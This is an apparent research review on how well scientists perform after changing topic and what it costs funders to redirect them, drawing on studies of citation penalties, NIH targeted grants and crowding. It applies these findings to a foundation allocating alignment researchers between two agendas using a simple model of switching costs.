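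The pattern was also less consistent across fields for COVID-19 papers. Larger pivots went with lower impact in 59.5% of the 111 fields tested, compared with 89.5% of 149 fields for other papers that year. Some fields had few COVID-19 papers, and random variation would pull the share towards half. The emergency may also have made some distant skills, such as epidemic forecasting, more valuable than usual.

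### Larger teams, new co-authors and grants

A scientist who lacks knowledge of a new subject can work with someone who has it, as scientists did during the pandemic. COVID-19 papers had 1.5 more authors (28% more) than was normal in their fields, and those authors worked with new colleagues unusually often. Among 2020 papers in general, pivots were larger when authors had more new co-authors.

Larger teams and teams with new members had more impact, but within each kind of team, authors who had moved further still did worse. This fits Gautheron's finding that collaborators made physicists more likely to enter a distant area, because help with entering a subject doesn't necessarily bring a newcomer up to the standard of people already in it.

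Grants made no obvious difference to the penalty either, which appeared in papers with and without an acknowledged grant. Funded papers were mostly close to their authors' previous work, and the share with a grant fell steadily as pivots grew, most sharply for COVID-19 research, since funders usually award grants for a particular line of work. The data therefore include few generously funded large pivots, and probably fewer still in which a funder paid for a year of retraining. Ordinary grants do not abolish the penalty, but these data are little evidence about the effect of support designed for people who are changing subject.

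Hill and colleagues still found a substantial penalty when they also controlled for authors' previous impact, career age, team size, new collaborators and funding together. They suggest that funders support a diverse set of scientists, so that some already work near whatever becomes urgent.

### How much of the penalty is a cost of moving?

The evidence on retractions makes it likely that moving causes some loss, but comparisons within authors give a more believable estimate of its size. Entering a new broad field raises the average pivot by about 0.2. Hill and colleagues associate this with a fall of roughly 2 percentage points in the hit rate in recent years, or 40% of the usual 5%. Using slopes from comparisons of each author's own papers, the fall is about half as large, between 0.8 and 1.1 points. That is still a meaningful loss, but some of it may reflect the effort scientists put into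 side projects or their reasons for moving.

How much the loss matters depends on what citations measure. A physicist who brings a useful technique into biology may help many biologists write highly cited papers, but that benefit doesn't appear in the physicist's own record. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025) reports on a review of an earlier draft of the study, commissioned by The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research. The evaluator praised the data and the breadth of the finding but thought the study had under-explored the benefits of pivoting. The evaluator also raised the timing of rewards, changes in what journals prefer, and the use of journals rather than fields to measure distance.

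The published study addresses two of these concerns fairly well. The penalty was similar after two, five and ten years, whereas it should shrink as citations accumulate if distant work only took longer to win recognition. The penalty also remained when Hill and colleagues measured pivots using 154 research fields instead of journals, although pivots above 0.5 became rare. Changing journal preferences are harder to rule out. The penalty may have grown partly because editors have become less welcoming to outsiders.

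The largest remaining gap in the evidence concerns the benefits to other people. Hill and colleagues examined one form of use outside academia and found that later patents cited high-pivot papers substantially less often. This makes it harder to argue that inventors were using work that scientists had overlooked. It doesn't settle the question for a field like alignment, where a paper may be valuable because it shows that a safety method fails, which few people would patent.

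A different objection is that newcomers do equally good work but lack the contacts to get it noticed. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) interprets the pivot penalty this way, as support for the cynical view that networks and pedigree drive recognition in science. The distinction matters to a funder because a researcher who loses only recognition may suffer personally, but the foundation still gets the results it paid for. The foundation also loses if the researcher's judgement is worse in the new subject.

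Hill and colleagues tested this by comparing papers by the same author in the same journal. These papers reach roughly the same readers under the same name, so differences in reputation should matter less. The penalty fell from 4.1 to 3.1 percentage points, a reduction of 26%. At first sight, this suggests that reputation and audience account for a quarter of the penalty and the work itself accounts for the rest.

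Reputation could account for less than a quarter of the penalty. Journals select papers partly on quality, so comparing papers accepted by the same journal also removes some of the difference in quality. But some of the remaining penalty could still come from reputation, because a general journal has readers in many subjects, and an author well known to its immunologists may be unknown to its statisticians. The comparison does count against the view that reputation explains nearly all of the penalty, because an author who has published twice in one specialist journal is hardly an outsider there.

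Finally, the study measures single papers, while the foundation wants its researchers to move permanently. Each paper's pivot is measured relative to the scientist's work in the previous three years. Suppose a scientist has six papers in that three-year window, each with 40 references to journal A, then starts writing papers with 40 references each to journal B. The first new paper has a pivot of 1. Once two new papers have joined the six old ones in the window, the next has a pivot of 0.68. When all the old papers have dropped out of the window, the pivot is 0, even if the scientist is still learning the subject.

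The penalty therefore mostly describes early work after a move and one-off papers in a new field that nobody meant to follow up. A scientist who commits to a subject for five years should improve, so the long-run loss in quality could be much smaller than the first papers suggest. But because the penalty is measured per paper, it misses time spent learning without publishing, such as a scientist's first year in a new subject. For a funder in a hurry, that delay may matter more than the loss in quality.

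### Changing discipline before a PhD

If scientists produce less after changing topic because their expertise is less useful there, those who move before they have much expertise should lose less output. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, examined 171,347 PhD applications to a large American research university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's previous degree was in a different subject from the programme. They measured the distance between subjects using the vocabulary of about ten million research abstracts. On their scale, going from computer hardware to theoretical computer science is a distance of 0.07, from physics to astronomy 0.32, and from psychology to neuroscience 0.64.

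Applicants who changed subject had slightly lower undergraduate grades. Even among people with similar academic records and backgrounds, those who moved an average distance between subjects were 0.8 percentage points less likely to be admitted, against a usual rate of 15%. This disadvantage is modest, equivalent to 0.06 grade points on a four-point scale. It appeared to be about three-quarters smaller for applicants with a referee who published in the new subject, though this difference was statistically clear on only two of the three measures of distance.

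Those who enrolled also took longer to finish. At any given time, a student who had changed subject by the average distance was 10.7% less likely to graduate than one who had not. But Xiang and colleagues found no significant difference in how many papers these students published or how often they were cited. The students were also not clearly more likely to be among the most productive or most cited in their year.

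This seems to conflict with Hill and colleagues, who found a penalty among scientists in the first three years of their publishing careers. The two results could both be right if a PhD gives people time to learn before others judge their work. A student can spend an extra year learning what they lack and then publish papers as good as anyone else's, whereas an established scientist who starts publishing on a new subject at once will produce weaker ones. If this is right, a funder can partly choose whether changing topic delays a researcher's papers or lowers their quality.

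There are also more mundane explanations. Xiang and colleagues could not find publication records for 28.4% of the students and assumed that they had published nothing, which may have obscured a real difference. The university had also rejected many of the applicants who changed subject, and those it accepted may have had strengths that grades do not measure. If so, as Xiang and colleagues acknowledge, the true disadvantage after enrolment could be greater than it looks. They also cannot tell whether changing subject delayed graduation, or whether people who like to change subject are more likely to leave.

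### Switching topic at different stages of a career

*Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (Zeng, Shen and colleagues, 2018) finds that how much output physicists lose by switching topics depends on when they switch. The study covered 3,420 scientists with at least 50 papers each in the journals of the American Physical Society. For each scientist, the researchers built a network linking papers that shared a reference, and treated each dense cluster as a topic. They then calculated how often two consecutive papers belonged to different topics.

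The most productive 10% of these physicists switched topics less often than the rest in the first 12 years of their careers, and more often after that. The 10% with the most citations per paper switched less often at every stage. Zeng and colleagues found similar results for 15,373 physicists with at least 20 papers and for 9,818 computer scientists.

Zeng and colleagues agree with Hill and colleagues on citations. The later-career result on output from Zeng and colleagues is probably weak evidence about leaving one topic for another, though it looks encouraging for a funder who hopes to move senior people. Modern physicists often work on several topics at once, so a switch in this study can be a return to something familiar. A professor whose students work on four projects will switch constantly and publish a great deal without having to start again. The sample also includes only people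 who published at least 50 papers, so it omits anyone whose career failed after an early change of topic.

Hill and colleagues' results on career stage are mixed. Among everyone who published a paper in 2010, the penalty was somewhat larger for those with longer careers. But when they took researchers with exactly five papers in the previous three years and compared each one's papers with their other work, the penalty was 5.0 percentage points in the first three years of a career, 3.7 in years four to nine, and 3.1 after that. This order fits Zeng and colleagues' finding that early switching is harder, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. There is therefore no good evidence that either junior or senior researchers can move without loss.

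### Moves inside machine learning

Alignment researchers who change agenda mostly make a much smaller change of topic than a criminologist who starts studying epidemics. If moving from interpretability to evaluations raised a researcher's pivot by 0.1, half as much as entering a new broad field, the within-author slopes would imply that the hit rate falls by only 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points. A move into agent foundations could easily be as large as a change of field. These examples are illustrative, because nobody has calculated pivot sizes for alignment agendas.

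Pivot size would be hard to calculate well for computer scientists, who publish heavily in conference proceedings. The database treats each year's proceedings as a separate journal, so someone who cites the same conference every year can seem to have changed topic. Hill and colleagues found that larger pivots went with higher impact in ten small fields. The three largest of those fields were branches of computing, including distributed computing and computer hardware. The bigger computing fields showed the usual pattern, in which larger pivots went with lower impact.

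The measure can also register a change of publication venue as a change of topic. Many language researchers have begun to publish at general machine-learning conferences, and *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) attributes this more to changing convention than to changing topics. It estimates that a paper receives 75% to 118% more citations at one of the general conferences than it would at a specialist one. A researcher who followed colleagues to the new venues could thus appear to pivot and gain citations while studying the same thing as before. Conversely, interpretability and evaluations researchers may cite the same few conferences and so appear to do similar work, despite having very different ideas of what makes a result convincing.

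The literature is also young, which should make it easier to catch up. According to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), large language models went from almost no papers to the largest topic at leading AI conferences within three years. But COVID-19 was an even newer subject, and scientists from distant fields were still at a disadvantage because virologists and vaccine researchers already had relevant skills. The same could happen in agendas such as the theory of debate, which rest on older disciplines.

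Hill and colleagues' data also end in 2020, before scientists had language models to help them with unfamiliar papers and code. In *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) followed 775,323 scientists, mainly in biomedicine, and found that the average pivot shrank until 2022, then grew from 0.226 to 0.242 by 2025. The increase was greatest among senior scientists, whose average rose from 0.223 to 0.256. This could mean that changing topic has become easier, but Zheng and colleagues did not measure the quality of the papers, and they caution that they cannot show that language models caused the change.

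The closest precedent in machine learning for a change of agenda is the arrival of deep learning. In that case, Bao and colleagues found that the citation penalty fell on researchers who stayed put. Impact kept rising with the size of the move, with no sign that a partial move was best for citations. Those who moved were adopting methods that the whole field was taking up, and their old expertise was quickly losing value. The foundation's researchers would be in a similar position if agenda B were succeeding and most of the field were turning to it. If agenda A had merely disappointed and B were still unproven, the ordinary pivot penalty would be the better guide.

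## What it costs to persuade scientists to change topic

Scientists' willingness to move is measured by the price of redirection, the extra funding it takes to persuade a scientist to work on a different topic. The pivot penalty describes the work of scientists who did change topic, so the foundation can't use it to estimate how many of its forty researchers would agree to move. An interpretability researcher might be able to build excellent evaluations but refuse because the work seems pointless, and another might move gladly into agent foundations but produce poor work for years.

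A scientist who expects to do worse after changing topic will want more in return for moving. A funder can end up paying extra for the move and then getting weaker work.

The most direct estimate of the cost of persuading scientists to change topic comes from biomedicine. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) examined how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency that funds medical research, offered money for work on particular topics.

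### Targeted calls at the National Institutes of Health

Scientists can apply for NIH funding through open competitions or targeted calls. In an open competition, they may propose almost anything that fits the agency's broad mission. In a targeted call, which the NIH calls a request for applications, the agency sets objectives, reserves money for them and convenes a separate panel to review the proposals.

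NIH staff told Myers that some calls begin with members of Congress asking for research on particular diseases, and others with staff wanting to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency has no active grants. Calls usually cover more than one topic. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, for example, the agency requested a Zika vaccine as part of a call for countermeasures against many bacteria and viruses.

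A scientist deciding whether to answer a funding call has to weigh the money against the topic's distance from their earlier work. Suppose scientists are as likely to answer a $20 million call on a somewhat unfamiliar topic as a $5 million call on a familiar one. The extra $15 million then makes up for the unfamiliarity. An observer can infer this trade-off from which calls scientists answer, without asking them.

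To measure distance, Myers used the method by which PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers, finds articles related to the one a reader is looking at. It scores the similarity of two documents, a and b, by adding up a product for every term j:

similarity(a, b) = Σⱼ w(j, a) × w(j, b), where w(j, x) = λ(j, x) × √(1/fⱼ)

λ grows with the number of times the term appears in document x, and fⱼ is how common the term is in the whole literature. Each document contributes one square root, so a shared term that is a hundred times rarer adds a hundred times as much to the score. Two papers about Zika therefore come out as much more similar than two papers that merely both used mice. Myers scored each call against each scientist's earlier publications.

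Scientists know that a large sum will attract many rivals, and some don't apply for that reason, which makes money look less attractive than it is. To correct for this, Myers first predicted each scientist's chance of applying from the size of the call and its similarity to the scientist's work. Myers then added up everyone else's predicted chances to get the number of rivals each scientist should expect, and re-estimated the chance of applying with that number held constant.

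The data covered about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call, and the scientist applied in roughly one in 1,800 of them. In one version of the estimates, a one standard deviation increase in similarity raised the chance of applying by 0.175 percentage points, while the same increase in the money on offer raised it by 0.041 points. If Myers had ignored competition, the estimate for money would have been only 0.024 points.

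Interest was also heavily concentrated among the scientists already closest to a call's topic. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

### The price of a small move

In *The Economics of Science*, a set of lecture slides, Myers (2023) puts the elasticity of science at about 0.1, meaning that 10% more expected funding changes the similarity between a scientist's new and old work by about 1%. A funder would have to offer about four times as much expected funding to make scientists indifferent to a change of one standard deviation.

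A standard deviation on this scale is a small move. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A close next project would be a trial of a dengue vaccine in the same species. A vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be one standard deviation further away, about as far as the average NIH applicant moves. On these estimates, the virologist would need a fourfold increase in expected funding to choose the HIV-like virus over dengue. An earlier working paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), expressed the fourfold increase as an extra $1 million a year.

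Myers's price is an expected sum, so it depends on an applicant's chance of winning as well as the size of the grant. An applicant with a one-in-four chance of winning $500,000 has an expected award of $125,000. Guaranteeing the same grant would quadruple that sum. Myers estimated the price from differences in the size of funding calls and didn't test guarantees. Judging by this arithmetic, though, a foundation could redirect researchers for less money by approaching them directly than by making them compete.

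Switching topics can require new equipment, and a single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000. Scientists also know less about the new topic and may prefer the old one. The price of persuading them includes all of these factors, and Myers's method cannot separate them. The estimate might be too high for a typical topic, because NIH staff aim some funding calls at subjects that scientists have neglected, perhaps for good reasons. Congressional requests could instead make it too low, since lobbying for research on a disease tends to coincide with better scientific opportunities.

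A funder's commitments can also raise the cost of persuading scientists to change topic. Gautheron suggests that collider specialists may have changed topic less than other physicists because huge investments in their machines gave them long-term work. By the same reasoning, a foundation that promises agenda A five years of support makes it more expensive to move A's researchers to agenda B.

### What the extra money buys

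The extra money in the fourfold figure is a research grant. It pays for assistants, equipment and experiments as well as persuading the scientist to apply, which makes the figure less alarming. A funder therefore needs to know how much research it gets for each dollar.

In practice, the NIH also paid much less than four times as much. Winners of targeted calls received about 9% more in their first year than winners of open competitions in the same research area and year. Among 529 scientists whose awards Myers could compare with their other awards, the difference was 22%. The scientists who answered a call tended to be those who had to change topic least, and a modest premium can be enough for them.

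Myers then compared the later publications of applicants in 4,949 targeted and 29,488 open applications. Applicants who win may be better scientists than those who lose, so Myers used differences in the chance of winning that came from how close an application fell to the funding cut-off. Targeted grants produced at least as many publications as open grants. With full controls for the applicants and their projects, winning either kind of grant raised the average standing of the journals applicants published in by about 7%. The winners' change of direction also persisted.

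The published article concludes that more productive applicants may more than offset the extra cost of targeted research. The working paper was more cautious and found the costs and benefits of the two kinds of funding quite similar. Both conclusions apply to targeted calls at the scale the NIH used. A much larger programme would have to recruit scientists whose work was further from the topic and who were harder to persuade.

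This result doesn't contradict the pivot penalty. The NIH announced a topic to roughly 140,000 potential applicants and funded a few of those who applied, so it could choose people who expected to do well. The foundation wants to move forty particular people. Some of them would never have answered a call for agenda B, and the foundation has no reason to expect them to be unusually productive there.

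Researchers may also change their proposals more than their research. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compares EU research programmes with NIH funding, using both the descriptions of funded projects and the resulting publications. Strategic funding clearly changed the projects but had a more moderate effect on the published work. A foundation that counted grants labelled "agenda B" could easily overestimate how much research it had redirected.

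### Larger and longer grants

A funder might hope that researchers will change topic if they are given enough money and time to try something new, without being told which topic to choose. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tested this idea by surveying professors at the 150 American universities and colleges with the most research funding. They asked each professor to imagine suddenly receiving a grant for any research project, and randomly varied the grant's size and length. The professors then chose from five ways the grant would change their work: riskier projects, faster work, projects less related to their current research, larger versions of ongoing projects, or more accurate and reliable results.

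Larger grants made professors more likely to choose to expand their existing work, rather than do something less related to it, than smaller grants did. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Both larger and longer grants reduced professors' emphasis on speed, which suggests that scientists often race one another for funding.

All of these effects were small. Changing a grant's size or length by a realistic 15% to 30% altered the probability of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Myers and Tham conclude that the design of a grant does more to determine who applies than to change what recipients do.

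They also asked how professors would trade money against time. They assumed that a professor values a grant of amount A and duration D according to

value = α × A^γ × D^(1 − γ)

and estimated γ at about 0.8. A 1% increase in the amount is then worth four times as much as a 1% increase in the duration, since 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. On average, professors would give up about $50,000 of a grant to make it last one year longer. For a grant that pays $200,000 a year, that is a quarter of a year's money.

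The answers are hypothetical, and professors may misjudge what they would do with a windfall. Professors also have salaries and can usually expect to win more grants, which may explain why they care so little about how long a grant lasts. An alignment researcher who depends entirely on one grant could reasonably care much more, especially if the first year on a new agenda yields nothing to show the next funder.

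If untargeted money mostly enlarges existing projects, a funder who wants scientists to change fields has to fund the move explicitly. The Good Science Project, which proposes reforms to science funding, suggests "field-shift" grants for established scientists who start work in an entirely new area. It considers the NIH's existing awards of this kind, worth about $40,000, far too small to tempt people who often hold millions of dollars in grants. It also recommends that recipients temporarily stop writing, reviewing and supervising grants in their former field, so that they don't keep their influence there while gaining it in the new one. It acknowledges that some expertise would be lost, and recommends checking that the old field can withstand a scientist's departure before funding the move.

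### When money raises salaries first

Experienced specialists take years to train, so when funding for a topic suddenly rises, several employers bid for much the same people. They pay more, but the amount of research barely changes at first.

Suppose a 1% rise in pay increases the supply of experienced researchers on agenda B by 0.25%. If funders double what they spend on salaries, pay rises by 74% and the number of researchers by only 15%. Several years later, when more people have trained for the work, a 1% rise in pay might increase supply by 2%. The same doubling of spending would then raise pay by 26% and the number of researchers by 59%.

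In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used survey data to show that the pay of American scientists and engineers rose significantly when the federal government spent more on research. The effect was particularly strong for those in defence-related work, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. Most research spending goes on salaries, and Goolsbee estimated that studies which ignored the increase in pay had overstated the effectiveness of government research spending by 30% to 50%. Companies without government funding also had to pay their scientists more, which discouraged them from doing research.

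Higher pay can still be useful, because it may keep people from leaving the subject and students can see from it which skills are in demand. But if spending on agenda B doubles in a year, research on B has not necessarily doubled. This is a serious concern in alignment, where funding is growing fast and experienced people are already scarce.

### Opening a field and crowding it

Scientists also change topic when nobody pays them to. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died while still active in research. They identified each scientist's narrow subfields with the PubMed method that Myers later used, and compared these subfields with similar ones whose leading scientists were still alive.

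After a leading scientist died, their former collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in the scientist's subfields. People who had never collaborated with the scientist published about 8% more, and these papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Many of these people came from outside the subfield and drew on different earlier work. They had apparently been reluctant to challenge its leader, or had expected the leader's allies to make entry difficult.

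The reception these scientists expected had been part of what deterred them from changing topic, and that deterrent weakened without anyone offering a larger grant. They chose when and where to enter, so their success need not conflict with the pivot penalty. Myers adds that studies based on publications can include only successful moves, since someone who tried to enter and failed leaves no paper.

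A funder could try to lower this barrier by asking established researchers on agenda B to supervise newcomers, or by funding groups that don't depend on the existing leaders' approval. These two approaches may conflict, because the people best able to teach B are often the ones whose dominance discourages outsiders.

Some mathematicians have left a subject because others arrived. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and over 300 settled in the United States. Soviet mathematics had developed largely apart from the West and was much stronger in some fields than in others, so the new arrivals crowded certain American specialities and hardly affected the rest.

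Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Cognitive Mobility*, found that American mathematicians tended to move away from the fields where the newly arrived Soviets were strong, rather than staying or joining those fields to learn from them. In an earlier study, *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), they had found that Americans whose research overlapped with the Soviets' became less productive and were more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing. The newcomers' papers roughly made up for the lost output, and there was little sign that American mathematics as a whole had grown.

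If something similar happened in alignment, moving forty researchers onto agenda B could add fewer than forty to it, because some of the people already there would leave. Crowding is probably less severe in alignment than it was in mathematics, because American universities had a limited number of posts for mathematicians in the 1990s, whereas alignment funders are trying to fill new ones. Crowding could still occur where something other than money is scarce, such as access to a company's strongest models or the attention of a few good mentors.

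### What differs in alignment

Much alignment research takes place inside companies, where managers can reassign staff without holding a competition or offering each person a larger grant. But employees who dislike their new agenda can put less effort into it or leave. Those with the best outside offers can leave most easily, so a company may lose some of its best researchers within months of reassigning them.

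Alignment researchers also need to buy less when they change topic. The virologist in Myers's example might have to equip a laboratory, while an interpretability researcher can use the same chips for evaluations. Moving between the empirical agendas should therefore cost less than an equally large change of topic in biomedicine, though nobody has estimated the cost of either.

Beliefs probably matter more than equipment. Many people work on alignment because they want to reduce the risk from advanced AI, so they will ask how much good they could do on agenda B before they ask what it pays. If the foundation can show them that agenda A is failing, some will switch without extra pay, and a few may accept a pay cut. A researcher who thinks that B is useless, or that it makes dangerous systems more capable, may refuse any sum. An average price could badly mislead a funder, because it would combine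 people who need only a good argument with others who would not switch at any price.

Before it cuts any funding, the foundation could ask its forty researchers what evidence would persuade them to leave A. If most of them name results they expect within months, it may be better to pay for those experiments than to offer larger grants for B. The answers would also help the foundation distinguish researchers who disagree about the science from those who agree but cannot go a year without publishing. It could offer the second group a guaranteed grant to cover the time they need to learn.

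Disagreement also has some value to the field. In a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu, which Myers discusses in the lecture slides, scientists put too little effort into technologies that cannot yet earn them anything, because someone else may surpass their improvements before there is demand for them. Switching costs and differences in belief counteract this by keeping some people on subjects that look unrewarding now. If every alignment researcher could easily be moved to the most promising agenda of the year, few would be working on the alternatives when opinion changed.

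Pay is harder for a philanthropic funder to control. AI companies want many of the same engineers and researchers, for both alignment and capabilities work, and they can offer shares as well as salaries. A nonprofit that wants an experienced evaluator has to compete with those offers, whatever the evaluator thinks of its agenda. If it raises its salaries to match, it may draw people from other nonprofits already working on agenda B, which would add nothing to the total effort on that agenda. The foundation might do better to make some of its offers to newcomers, who have not yet specialised and have less to give up.

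## How switching costs change the best split of effort

Suppose the foundation's forty researchers had not yet specialised. Agendas A and B both look promising, A somewhat more so, and the staff have to decide how many people should start on each. In a few years they will learn which agenda works, but anyone who started on the wrong one will be hard to move. If people could switch easily, the staff could start everyone on A and move them to B if A failed, but the harder it is to switch, the more the initial split matters.

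A small illustrative model, with invented numbers, makes this trade-off precise. It shows which features of a field should lead a funder to spread researchers across agendas and which should lead it to concentrate them.

### A model with two agendas

Exactly one of the two agendas works. It is A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. A share x of the researchers starts on A and the rest start on B. After a fraction t of the available time, everyone learns which agenda works, and the people on the wrong one move. Movers lose a fraction c of what they would otherwise have produced in the remaining time.

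Someone who starts on the wrong agenda can therefore give the right one only this fraction of their total effort, the recoverable share:

k = (1 − t)(1 − c)

If the news comes halfway through and movers lose half their output, k is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Counting the whole workforce on the right agenda from the start as 1, the effective effort on the working agenda is

x + k(1 − x) if A works, and (1 − x) + kx if B works.

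The value of the research is the logarithm of this effort, so every doubling of effort adds the same amount of value. The funder chooses x to maximise

V = p ln[x + k(1 − x)] + (1 − p) ln[(1 − x) + kx]

The two amounts in square brackets always add up to 1 + k. Choosing x therefore means dividing a fixed total between the case where A works and the case where B works. With logarithmic value, the best division is in proportion to the probabilities, because at that point a little more effort in one case gains exactly as much expected value as it loses in the other. The funder wants x + k(1 − x) to equal p(1 + k), which rearranges to

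x = [p(1 + k) − k] / (1 − k)

If the formula gives more than 1, everyone should start on A. The table uses p = 0.7 and t = 0.5. Effective effort is the number of researchers who would have produced the same output by working on the right agenda the whole time.

| Output lost by movers (c) | Recoverable share (k) | Best share starting on A | Number starting on A and B | Effective researchers if A works | Effective researchers if B works |
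|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 100% | 40 and 0 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 83% | 33 and 7 | 35 | 15 |
| 1 | 0 | 70% | 28 and 12 | 28 | 12 |

The foundation should start everyone on A if researchers who switch agendas would lose less than about 14% of their output, even though A has a 30% chance of being wrong. As the loss rises above 14%, the best share of researchers to start on A falls. It reaches 70%, the probability that A works, when researchers who switch can no longer do useful work.

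The exact split matters less than the table suggests. If movers lose half their output and the foundation mistakenly starts everyone on A, it loses the equivalent of 3% of its total effort, or about one researcher. Mistakes matter more when people cannot move at all (c = 1). In that case, choosing a split of 36 and 4 instead of 28 and 12 loses the equivalent of 14% of total effort.

### Late news and short deadlines

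The best split depends on t and c only through k, so late news affects it in the same way as a high switching cost. For example, k is 0.25 if researchers move halfway through and lose half their output, or if they move three-quarters of the way through and lose none. If the news comes at the very end, the best share of effort on A is 70%, however easily people can move.

Late news does more harm when researchers have to retrain, because a year of retraining takes up a larger share of the time that remains. Suppose it takes three years to find out whether A works, and a researcher who then moves spends one year learning the new agenda. With twenty years available, k is 16/20 = 0.8 and everyone should start on A. With five years, k is 1/5 and the best share on A is 80%. With four, k is 0 and the best share is 70%. Two funders who agree about both agendas could therefore prefer different portfolios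 because one expects powerful AI sooner. In this model, that funder should split its researchers more evenly.

A funder can also raise k by learning the answer earlier. With c at 0.5, learning it a quarter of the way through instead of halfway raises the best share of effort on A from 83% to 94%. An experiment that could expose a flaw in A early therefore has some of the same benefit as a retraining programme, and it may be cheaper.

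### Moves that are easier in one direction

So far a move from A to B has cost as much as a move from B to A. That is unlikely if A is an empirical agenda such as evaluations and B is a theoretical one such as agent foundations, which is probably harder to enter than to leave. Let k_A be the recoverable share for people who start on A, and k_B for people who start on B. The best split is then

x = p / (1 − k_A) − (1 − p)k_B / (1 − k_B)

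Suppose people who start on A lose 80% of their output if they move to theory, while theorists lose 20% if they move to A. The average loss is still 50%, and A has the same 70% chance of being right. But if the news comes at the halfway point, the best share on A drops from 83% to 58%, or 23 of the forty. Theorists are useful if B works and still fairly useful if it doesn't, so the foundation gives up less by starting people on theory.

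This applies only to people who are able and willing to do good work on either agenda before they specialise. It is a reason to send those people to the agenda that is harder to enter later, and not to worry much about the balance between two neighbouring agendas. If people can move between interpretability and evaluations at a switching cost below 14%, the foundation can correct that balance when the news arrives.

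With more than two agendas, moving people indirectly may lose less output than moving them directly. Suppose interpretability has failed and ten people must join agent foundations. Interpretability researchers who made that move might each lose 80% of their output. If debate theorists would lose 30% by moving to agent foundations, and interpretability researchers would lose 30% by replacing them, each pair of moves would lose 60% in total. Gautheron treats the reallocation of research effort as an optimal transport problem, which means finding the set of moves that turns one distribution into another with the smallest total loss. Gautheron suggests that estimated switching costs could in principle predict such transfers for any chosen target. However, the indirect route disrupts twice as many people, and a funder would have to persuade all of them.

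### Does doubling the effort always add the same amount?

The case for spreading researchers across both agendas depends heavily on the assumption that value grows with the logarithm of effort. If value instead rises in proportion to effort, each person who starts on A rather than B adds 1 − k units of effective effort when A works and removes the same amount when B works. Because A is more likely to work, everyone should start on A whatever the switching cost. With k = 0.25, starting everyone on A gives an expected effective effort of 0.775, compared with 0.725 for starting 83% there. Switching costs therefore favour spreading only where returns diminish, so that the first few researchers on B add more value than the last few on A.

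There is a reasonable theoretical case that each doubling of total effort in a research area brings roughly the same benefit. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt considers an area with many separate problems, whose difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude. He assumes that harder problems are no more valuable on average, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the next best. If people solve the easiest problems first, each doubling of effort then solves about as many new problems as the last, since there are about as many between difficulty 10 and 20 as between 20 and 40.

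The result doesn't require researchers to choose problems in that order. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, people work in parallel on 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. An extra unit of effort is about a quarter as valuable after 1,000 units as after 200, close to the fifth that exactly logarithmic returns would give.

Alignment may not satisfy these conditions. Cotton-Barratt warns that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field, and some alignment agendas are only a few years old. Returns could also diminish faster than logarithmically. According to *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, if lines of inquiry differ in promise by many orders of magnitude and people can tell roughly which are best, progress approaches a fixed ceiling as effort increases. This curve closely resembles a logarithm over a wide range, so it would not change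 the advice much.

In practice, the foundation is not the only funder. Diminishing returns depend on everyone's work, so the formula describes the best split for the field as a whole. If nobody can move and other funders already support 40 researchers on each agenda, the foundation should put all 40 of its own on A, which brings the field to 80 on A and 40 on B. If the others instead have 70 people on A and 10 on B, the foundation should put 14 on A and 26 on B. A funder that diversifies its own grants without looking at everyone else's could easily make the field's split worse.

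### Agendas that need a minimum of effort

Some research is worth little until it is nearly complete. The Global Priorities Project gives the example of a task of unknown difficulty that also includes a repetitive part known to take 1,000 units of work. Any effort below 1,000 units is certain to fail, and returns around that point are far from logarithmic.

The best split can then reverse. If k is still 0.25 and twenty researchers start on each agenda, whichever agenda works has its original twenty plus the equivalent of five more from the movers. That is 25 of the forty, or an effective effort of 0.625. If success requires an effective effort of 0.6, or 24 researchers, the even split succeeds whichever agenda is right, while starting everyone on A succeeds only 70% of the time. If success requires 0.7, or 28 researchers, the even split always fails, while starting everyone on A still succeeds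 70% of the time.

A higher switching cost now favours concentration. At a requirement of 0.6, an even split is enough if movers lose at most 60% of their output. If they lose more, neither agenda reaches the requirement, and the foundation does better by concentrating on A. The shortage of time that favoured spreading under logarithmic returns may also favour concentration here, because each agenda has fewer researcher-years in which to finish anything.

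How many people an agenda needs is partly an empirical question. *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size* (Kenna and Berche, 2010) uses university groups' quality scores from the British government's 2008 research assessment. In its model, a group's strength comes from its members and the links between them. A group of N people has N(N − 1)/2 possible links, so average quality rises as the group grows. Beyond some size, people can no longer work with all their colleagues, the group splits into smaller ones, and quality levels off or rises more slowly. The paper estimates this size for each subject and defines critical mass as half of it. A new recruit to a group below critical mass adds less to the subject's total strength than the same person would to a large group.

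They estimate the critical mass at 2 or fewer for pure mathematics, about 6 for applied mathematics and about 13 for physics. For computer science, values of roughly 6, 16 and 25 fitted the data almost equally well, which they attribute to its branches working in different ways. Small groups are common even in established subjects. *Statistics of statisticians* (2011) applies the same method to British groups in statistics and operational research and finds that about a quarter were below the critical mass of 9.

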